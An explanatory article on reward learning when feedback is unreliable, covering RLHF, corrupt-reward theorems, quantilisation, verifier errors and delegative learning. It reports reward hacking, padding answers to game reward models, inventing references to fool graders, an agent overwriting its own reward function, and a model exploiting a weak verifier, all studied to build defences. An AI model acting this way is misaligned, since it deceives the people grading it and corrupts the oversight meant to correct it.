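# Reward learning when feedback becomes unreliable, and the gaming of reward models and human graders

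## How feedback trains a system, and how it can stop being informative

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher scores. In a board game, the rules determine the score. For tasks without such rules, like writing a useful summary or keeping a house clean, developers rely on a substitute for their own judgement, called a feedback source. This can be a sensor, a program that checks results, a person who rates them, or a second model that predicts the person's rating. Reward learning is the problem of inferring from this feedback what the developers want.

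The observed reward is the score the system receives. The true reward is how good the outcome is by the developers' intended standard, which the system never sees directly. Training succeeds as long as the observed reward rises and falls with the true reward. This stops happening in unreliable states, where the source gives no feedback, gives random feedback, or errs in a consistent direction. The effect on training depends largely on whether training only passes through these states or pushes the system towards them.

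### States, actions and policies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. At first the policy is random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

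The thermostat's reward is meant to depend on the temperature of the room, but the device only has a thermometer reading. If someone hangs the thermometer directly above the heater, the same algorithm will learn to keep the thermometer at 70°F while the room stays cold.

For a language model, the policy is the neural network that produces the text. The state and action are usually defined in one of two ways. In *KTAE* (2025), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. An episode then has one step, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. In a chat, the prompt includes the earlier turns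 and any instructions the developer has placed before them.

The one-step picture is less accurate when a model uses tools or talks with a user over many turns. The model's commands can change the files it reads later, and its claims can change what the user believes and asks next. The state then includes those files and beliefs, some of which the model can't observe. In a one-step episode, a model can benefit from an unreliable feedback source only by writing an answer that the source misjudges, but with tools and a continuing conversation, it may be able to influence the source itself.

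### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a language model on people's judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, established the usual procedure. Its developers first trained an existing model to imitate good answers, using roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's account. They then collected human comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and trained the language model against the reward model on a further 31,000 prompts.

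In the comparison stage a grader sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. To get from picks to scores, developers assume a formula for how graders choose. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. With prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and reward $r$, it gives the probability that the grader picks $y_1$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\beta r(x,y_1)} + e^{\beta r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

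The rationality parameter β measures how closely a person's picks follow the reward. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, imagine a system that recommends research papers to a student and asks professors which kinds are more relevant. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student and papers on benchmarks are worth 5. A professor with β = 50 picks applications practically every time. The probability of picking applications falls to 50.75% at β = 0.01 and to exactly 50% at β = 0.

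Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the graders' choices as probable as possible. For each pair of responses, the training algorithm reduces the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the penalty, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

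Developers commonly set β to 1 for every grader. They cannot estimate it from the comparisons alone, because doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves each probability unchanged. A careless grader therefore looks the same as a careful one facing small differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the reward is already known. The formula also assumes that, for any positive β, the better response is always more likely to win. It cannot represent a grader who consistently prefers the worse response because it is longer or more confident, so the fitted model will give that response the higher reward.

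The last stage trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and r̂ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, programs estimate it token by token from the difference in log-probabilities. The weight τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for this weight too; it has nothing to do with the grader's rationality.)

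Developers add the penalty because an unconstrained policy may find responses that the imperfect reward model overrates. The exact solution of the objective shows how much protection the penalty gives. In that solution, each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\tau}$. Suppose the original model writes a certain bad response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 5 points and every other response 0. The trained policy writes it 13% of the time with τ = 1, and 96% of the time with τ = 0.5. The penalty depends on how unusual a response was for the original model, not on whether its score is right.

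*KTAE* reports that recent training for mathematical reasoning typically sets the KL weight to zero. Lambert describes several 2026 training recipes that give specialist models extensive reinforcement learning in their own domains and then merge them into one. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer. Like any other feedback source, this program can be wrong. If a test suite passes faulty code, for example, the model can learn to exploit that error.

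### What makes feedback informative

Feedback is informative about reward if different true rewards make different feedback likely. A learner that reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each possible reward function $r$ by the probability of the feedback $f$ under that function, and rescales:

$$P(r \mid f) = \frac{P(f \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(f \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

If $P(f \mid r)$ is the same for every candidate, it cancels, and the learner believes afterwards exactly what it believed before.

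A learner might assign a 70% probability to response A being worth two points more than response B, and a 30% probability to the reverse. A grader then picks A.

| β | Chance of picking A if A is better | Chance of picking A if B is better | Belief that A is better, after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 74% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 94.5% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

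At β = 0 the belief stays at 70% whichever option the grader picks, even after a thousand more picks. At β = 0.1 a single pick provides little information, but the information accumulates over many picks. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues prove that with unlimited random comparisons, beliefs converge on the true reward for any positive, finite β.

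An accurate grader can be uninformative about some questions. In the example of the professors, the best recommendation depends on whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, while benchmark papers are worth 5 either way. The professor with β = 50 picks applications in both cases, so the answer doesn't show which value is right. A noisier professor mistakenly picks benchmarks more often when the gap is small, so the frequency of those mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues find that asking the less rational grader is often better for this reason.

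All of this assumes that the learner knows β. If the grader chooses at random but the learner assumes β = 1, the first pick of A still raises the learner's belief from 70% to 94.5%, even though the pick provides no evidence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that overestimating β badly damages the inferred reward, while underestimating it does much less harm, and they advise erring on the low side. A single β per grader may also be too coarse. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, so reliability depends on the state as well as the grader.

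### Silence, noise and systematic error

A silent source gives no score. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the learner no longer receives them. Researchers mark this with a separate symbol for "no reward observed", because silence differs from a score of zero. Suppose each step of honest work scores −1 until the task is done. If the training program records silence as 0, the learner scores best by staying where nobody is watching. Silence can also be the agent's choice. In one example in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can switch monitoring on with a button, but it has to give up some reward to learn how its actions are scored.

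A random source gives scores that do not depend on the true reward, as when a grader with β = 0 chooses entirely at random. A learner gains nothing on average by going where the scores are random, provided that they average no higher than the scores for honest work elsewhere. With a reward model, however, the grader labels a pair at random only once, and the model fits that label and afterwards gives much the same score whenever the policy writes something similar. Noise in a small set of labels can therefore become a fixed error, and the policy can move towards the errors that happen to favour it.

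Systematic error in the reward is more dangerous than random error, because averaging over more data removes random error but leaves systematic error in place. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum score. Suppose the shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while cleaning has an observed and true reward of 0.8. An algorithm that maximises observed reward will choose the shower, and more data will only confirm that choice. Methods built for noisy rewards don't help, because they assume the observed reward is right on average. Systematic error that makes the reward too low also does harm, because the learner avoids a good state, but only error that makes it too high rewards the learner for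 seeking out the place where the feedback fails.

Feedback can be systematically wrong and still be informative. If a grader always picks the worse of two responses and the learner knows this, the learner can recover the correct order by reversing each choice. The shower sensor provides no information because its reading is stuck at the maximum. From the scores alone, the learner may be unable to tell which of its sources are sound, reversed or stuck. The formal model of corrupt states makes this difficulty precise.

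### Gaming, manipulation and tampering

A learner can profit from an upward error in several ways, which differ in what happens to the source.

Gaming a reward model leaves the source of the feedback unchanged. If graders tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model will have learned to score length, and a policy can raise its score by padding its answers without helping any reader. The boat-racing program that Everitt and colleagues cite similarly raised its game score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

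Grader manipulation changes what a person believes, notices or wants. Suppose a model cannot find support for a claim and invents a plausible reference. A grader who does not look it up believes the claim is well founded and rates the answer highly, even though the model has not done the task any better.

Tampering interferes with the process that produces the feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward.

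The boundaries between these terms vary from paper to paper. The 2019 paper separates tampering from gaming, as described above, but the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "feedback tampering" for influence on the users who train a reward model, which would include much of what counts as manipulation here. Distinguishing influence on people from interference with machinery is useful because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce padding in answers by training the reward model on padded answers that graders marked down. But even a perfectly accurate reward model doesn't protect against an agent that can overwrite the model's output. Locking the files can help prevent that, but it doesn't help a grader who has been misled.

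### Detecting, discounting and avoiding

The proofs and experiments that follow test three responses to states where the feedback source is unreliable. One is detection, which means finding those states. This usually requires evidence beyond the score, because a stuck sensor and an excellent outcome can produce the same number.

Discounting here means giving a piece of feedback less weight, or none, not the older reinforcement learning sense of valuing later rewards less. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it amounts to assuming a lower β for the doubtful comparisons, which have no effect at β = 0. Discounting works well against random error. It helps against systematic error only if the learner has some indication of which feedback to distrust. A learner that discounts too freely also discards sound feedback.

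Avoidance means steering the policy away from states where the source may be wrong. The KL penalty does this roughly, by keeping the policy close to the kind of text it produced at the start, without identifying which states are unreliable. Pessimism is more selective because the learner uses a deliberately low estimate of reward wherever it is uncertain. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that can never observe the outcome of going left. A pessimistic agent assumes that a snake is there and goes elsewhere, so if the left-hand path led to something good, the agent would never collect it.

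## Proofs that reward alone cannot reveal corrupt states

In the 2017 paper that describes the robot in the shower, Everitt and colleagues also formally model corrupt states. They use the model to prove how much true reward a learner can lose if observed reward is its only evidence.

### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state. The corrupt reward version adds a corruption function $C$, which takes the true reward $\dot R(s)$ of a state $s$ and returns the number that the learner receives there:

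$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if they differ there. In a sound state, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The mathematics doesn't depend on the cause of the corruption, so the same model covers a software bug, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked channel.

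The model simplifies the learner's task by assuming that the learner always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues leave the cases where these assumptions fail as open questions. A more realistic model would only make the task harder, so the impossibility results carry over to it.

They measure performance by regret, which is the true reward that a policy $\pi$ fails to collect in an environment $\mu$ over $t$ steps:

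$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $\dot G_t$ is the expected total true reward, and the best policy $\pi'$ is chosen with knowledge of $\mu$. The learner knows only that $\mu$ belongs to some class of environments, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any of them. If cleaning has a true reward of 0.8 per step and showering has a true reward of 0, a robot that showers for 100 steps has a regret of 80, even though its observed total of 100 is the highest possible.

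### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a class of environments contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image.

1. Take any environment with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Its mirror image has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and its corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward in the mirror image is $C_s(1-(1-\dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, exactly as in the original.
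2. A policy chooses its actions from what it has observed, so it behaves identically in both environments. At every step the two true rewards add up to 1. A policy that earns $G$ over $t$ steps in the original therefore earns $t-G$ in the mirror image.
3. Let $M$ be the most that any policy can earn in the original and $m$ the least. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror image is then $t-m$. The policy's regret is $M-G$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the mirror image.
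4. These two regrets add up to $M-m$, whatever the policy does, so one of them must be at least $(M-m)/2$. In the environment where $M-m$ is largest, $M-m$ is also the regret of the worst possible policy, which gives the theorem.

In both environments, the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 during cleaning. In the original environment, the shower is worth 0 and cleaning is worth 0.8. In the mirror image, the shower is worth 1 and cleaning is worth only 0.2, so the faulty reading is the one during cleaning.

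| What the robot does for 100 steps | Regret in the original | Regret in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Always showers | 80 | 0 |
| Always cleans | 0 | 80 |
| Spends half its time on each | 40 | 40 |

A person would dismiss the mirror image because people know, independently of the sensor, that a robot in the shower does nothing for the house. The robot in the theorem has only the sensor's readings, and more of them would not help because both environments always produce the same ones.

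Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because observed reward has no connection to true reward if every kind of corruption is possible. They take the theorem as a reason to state exactly which kinds of corruption a learner might face.

### A limit on corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states rather than the gap between observed and true reward. That gap can be large, as in the shower example and the boat race, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero. They assume that designers can guarantee some states are safe, for example those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining risky states are corrupt.

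They also assume an easy environment. The learner can get from any state to any other and can stay in any of them. Good states are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Two idealised learners face this environment. Each starts with a probability for every environment in the class and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. One maximises expected observed reward, while the other maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The second learner would stay out of the shower if it concluded that the shower's reading was false.

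It can do just as badly. With $n$ risky states, of which as few as two are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues construct classes of environments in which both learners have a worst-case regret per step of $1-1/n$ in the long run. (In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues give the formula with the total number of states in place of $n$.)

For example, suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the safe states have a true reward of only 0.1, so retreating to them gains nothing. After visiting every state, the learner settles in the one with an observed reward of 1.0, which is the right choice if all the observed rewards are correct. But that state's true reward may be 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 may have a true reward of 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in that case, and good states are as common as before. Because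 the observed rewards are also the same, the learner stays where it is and earns 0.1 per step instead of 1.0, a regret of 0.9 per step.

Distrusting suspiciously high readings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a learner starts with the belief that a perfect score usually means a fault, and settles in the state that shows 0.7. Another environment gives the same readings, but there the state showing 0.7 is worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is worth 1.0. Whatever reading the learner comes to favour, a corrupt state could be producing it. The readings are equally likely in all of these environments, so the learner can choose between them only by its starting beliefs, which no later reading can test. The proof requires only that the learner end up with a single favourite state in some environment. This is true for almost all starting beliefs, except some very uniform ones.

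This is a worst-case result. Given its starting beliefs, the Bayesian learner still has the lowest expected regret of any policy, and it will usually do well if those beliefs are realistic. The danger is that corrupt states may not be randomly distributed. In the shower and boat race examples, they are the states that a reward-maximising learner seeks out.

The theorem also depends on each state being "self-observing", meaning that the learner finds out about a state's reward only by being there, so it never gets evidence against an inflated reading. The proof would not apply if the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth (decoupled feedback), or if it could assume that neighbouring states have similar rewards and look for sudden jumps.

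### Choosing at random among the better options

In the ten-state example, a learner that picked a state at random and stayed there would average at least 0.55 per step in each of the environments described. That is far better than the Bayesian learner's 0.1 in the bad cases, but this strategy ignores the rewards. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among the better options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, explains the motive with the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

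Everitt and colleagues adapt the rule to corrupt rewards. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

The bound on its regret follows from counting. Good states are common, so at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all $|S|$ states is on the list. At most $q$ of the listed states are corrupt, and at worst those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

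$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

A high threshold makes the non-corrupt states on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list, so corrupt states can make up more of it. The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives a regret per step of at most $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. The threshold is about 0.97 and the bound is 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but they change to 0.8 and 0.36 if one in 25 is corrupt. In an easy environment, a random pick among all states earns at least 0.5 on average, so the bound improves on it only when fewer than about 8.6% of states are corrupt.

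Randomness helps here because it breaks the link between what the agent prefers and where the corruption lies. It would not help if corrupt states were already scattered at random. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a sound state worth almost 1 and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An algorithm that adds randomness to its choice of action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser chooses between the two states and picks the sound one half the time.

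They tested the rule on a small grid that the agent can move around, treating it as 25 states. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the rule with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and with a "softmax" variant that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

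| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Observed reward would not have revealed the difference. It was about 0.92 for Q-learning in all three set-ups and between 0.84 and 0.98 for the quantilisers.

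With four goal tiles, picking equally among the five high-scoring tiles should give 0.72, close to the measured values. With one goal tile, picking equally between it and the corrupt tile should give 0.45, but all three quantilisers fell short of that. At δ = 0.8, the threshold from the formula for one corrupt state in 25, nearly every run must have ended on the corrupt tile, and the paper does not explain why. Individual runs also varied widely, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either a good outcome or almost nothing. Most tiles on the grid were worth little, so it was not an easy environment and the proven bound did not apply.

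Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by standing still. For other tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser, which picks among policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. Its bound is often weak, and they consider it impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs. They are more hopeful about particular cases, such as the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning there, so a quantiliser could probably choose from many winning policies by giving up only about 20% of the observed reward.

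Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied a version closer to Taylor's original, which starts from human demonstrations. A $q$-quantiliser (here $q$ is a fraction, not a number of corrupt states) ranks the demonstrated actions by the proxy reward, the imperfect score that designers can write down, and imitates a random one from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. In the earlier KL penalty example, the probability of an overrated response rose from 0.1% to at least 13%. A quantiliser with $q$ = 0.1 would produce that response at most 1% of the time, however much the reward model overrated it.

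The same factor limits the harm from the proxy's errors. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the demonstrated actions by at most $k$ on average, then it overrates the quantiliser's actions by at most $k/q$ on average. If the proxy can underrate actions by up to a fixed amount $c$, the limit rises to $k/q + c(1-q)/q$. If it can underrate them without limit, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the better guarantee.

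In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks (a car in a valley, a hopping robot and video pinball), the quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with $q$ = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee held.

Other objections are more general. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect methods that make agents optimise less strongly in general to be worth the loss in performance, since they restrict the agent's planning everywhere.

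### Language models trained on one score per output

When a language model is trained on one score per response, each prompt and its response together correspond to a state in the theorems, and the score is the only evidence of that state's true reward. If a reward model gives long answers high scores, long answers may be better, or the reward model may overrate length. The scores are equally consistent with both explanations, and scoring more answers with the same reward model does not show which is correct.

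Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a closely related result for training in which a program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the verifier never changes and that it accepts every correct response but may also accept incorrect ones. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are not. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so the full record of training has the same probability distribution, even if it includes the model's parameters and gradients. An alarm computed from that record is therefore just as likely to go off when the verifier makes no errors as when it makes some.

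By the same reasoning, no training rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Two worlds can produce the same verdicts even though the correct responses in one are the accepted errors in the other. A change to training that makes the errors rarer in one world then makes correct responses rarer in the other. This limit also applies to penalties that only keep the policy close to its starting point.

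These results concern guarantees that must hold for every standard of correctness that fits the verdicts. A developer who reads the responses can use other knowledge to rule out most of those standards. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can check a sum, even if the verifier can't.

An inaccurate score would still be harmless if raising it never lowered true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two 2022 theorems by Skalse and colleagues on whether such scores exist. If the set of possible policies is large and continuous, the only harmless scores are those that rank policies exactly as true reward does and trivial ones that rate them all the same. If the set is finite, a harmless score that is inaccurate but still useful exists under a mild condition, but the theorem does not provide a way to find it without knowing the true reward. Neural network training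 is closer to the continuous case, because it adjusts parameters continuously rather than choosing among a few finished models.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that gaming is a "structural inevitability" whenever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It draws on economic models in which workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. The proofs about corrupt states support the weaker conclusion that scores alone cannot guarantee a good outcome, though a particular training run may still have one. In small simulations by Moya and colleagues, the result depended on how many of the initially accepted responses were errors. At 10%, verifier reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

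They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got those two right and earlier digits wrong. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They repeated the training with audits that revealed whether an accepted response was correct, and used the results to steer the updates away from errors. The share of correct responses reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

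## Proofs that a second source of evidence can restore learning

The audits that Moya and colleagues added to their training runs worked because they supplied evidence that did not come from the verifier. Researchers have proved comparable results for the formal models, where the extra evidence can be a report about a state the learner is not in, the behaviour of a human advisor, or a visible sign that a reward is missing. Each proof assumes something about where the evidence is reliable, and some of these assumptions are much more demanding than others.

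### Judging a state from somewhere else

With decoupled feedback, as Everitt and colleagues define it, an agent no longer has to be in a state to find out what that state is worth. An agent in state $s$ receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s')\rangle$$

where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state, possibly $s$ itself, and $\hat R_s(s')$ is what $s'$ appears to be worth from $s$. If the agent cannot observe the reward of $s'$ from there, it gets a blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reports about all other states are blank.

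Several existing proposals fit this definition. An agent can watch a supervisor who knows the true reward, and infer that the supervisor's chosen action leads to states at least as good as the alternatives. It can learn from stories, which describe events and how they turned out. It can also receive an occasional careful human evaluation. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and occasional evaluations safest, because of how their feedback loops are built. A story can describe almost any state, wherever the agent hears it, whereas a supervisor's choices only compare states reachable from the current one.

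Decoupled reports can also be false. For example, a faulty story channel might carry only stories that praise the agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not the state the report describes. Any report the agent receives in a corrupt state may be false, while every report it receives in a sound state is either true or blank. As before, designers can guarantee that some states are safe, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt.

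The smallest example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner reads 0 in A and 1 in B. A decoupled learner gets readings for both states in each state, and both times it reads 0 for A and 1 for B. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

| True rewards of A and B | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
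|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | neither | neither |
| 0 and 0 | B | A and B |
| 1 and 1 | A | A and B |
| 1 and 0 | A and B | A and B |

If at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only the last row, which leaves three possible reward functions, while the decoupled learner is left with one.

### The majority vote

The decoupled learner succeeds here partly because its two sets of reports agree. Suppose instead that B looks worth 1 when observed from A but 0 when observed from B. One of the two states must be corrupt, but the learner cannot tell which. A report from a third state would show which one it is.

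The general theorem extends this idea. It applies when the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn every state's true reward in a finite expected time, provided that each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states.

A report from a safe state is true by assumption. If the agent has no such report, it takes a majority vote. At most $q$ of the reports are false, so more than $q$ are true. The true reports all give the same number, so the vote selects that number.

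The agent then only has to visit enough states to collect the reports. In the proof it moves at random, which gives an upper bound of $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, where $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, the bound is about two million billion steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but the bound is a poor guide to how long a sensible agent would need. Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified corrupt states as it went along and ignored their other reports.

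In the earlier ten-state example, two states were corrupt, so reports from five states would be enough to establish any given state's reward. Even if both corrupt states were among the five, the other three reports would still give the true reward of the state with the perfect score, which was only 0.1. The Bayesian learner that lost 0.9 per step in that example would then find the better state. Under the theorem's conditions, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

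The vote does not require independent errors, since all $q$ corrupt states could give the same false number and still be outvoted. But it fails if the thing the agent is asking about causes every observer to make the same error. If everyone who might advise a cleaning robot wrongly believes a certain solvent is harmless, every state gives the same false report about it. Every state is then corrupt, so no group of observers can be larger than $2q$. The robot sees the same unanimous agreement it would see if the solvent were harmless. This is how the no-free-lunch theorem carries over to decoupled feedback. Everitt and colleagues think their assumption suits sensor faults, and that supervisors who act irrationally or misjudge a situation probably call for a different analysis.

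### Handing control to an advisor

An agent that has to visit states to collect reports can also get stuck in one. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the environments apart until it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one. Kosoy calls the state with permanent losses a trap.

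Kosoy's solution gives the agent the extra option of letting an advisor choose an action. The agent then observes the advisor's action and the state that follows. In the 2019 paper, the reward is always reliable. An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), also includes corrupt states, in which both the reward and the advisor become unreliable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's first model of this kind, describes possible causes of corruption when the advisor is a human operator. The agent might sabotage the channel that carries the operator's data or manipulate the operator, or someone else might take the operator's place.

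The agent starts in a sound state. As long as the current state is sound, Kosoy assumes that the advisor

- never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state,
- never takes an action that gives up value in the long run, which excludes traps, and
- takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

There must also be a nearly optimal way to act that is certain to avoid corrupt states. The agent's hypotheses about the world must agree on the reward in situations that are sound under those hypotheses.

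Apart from avoiding traps, the advisor can be mediocre. In the discussion of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy gives an example in which one of three actions leads into a trap, another earns nothing and the third earns a reward of 1. An advisor who avoids the trap but picks almost evenly between the other two will earn about half of the available reward. An agent that learns from this advisor can earn nearly all of it, so delegating every time would be a poor strategy.

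In the 2019 paper's algorithm, the agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in that environment.

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor would never take that action in the current state under one or more of them, the agent delegates.
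3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when no action passes.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. Delegation also tends to provide information, because the agent delegates when the hypotheses don't settle what the advisor might do, and the advisor's choice then favors some hypotheses over others. Kosoy uses this information to limit how often the agent has to delegate.

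### Turning corrupt states into traps

The same algorithm can handle corrupt states after one change to the hypotheses. In each hypothesis, Kosoy replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that has a reward of zero and no way out. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no outcome could be worse. This makes corrupt states traps, so the protection against traps covers them.

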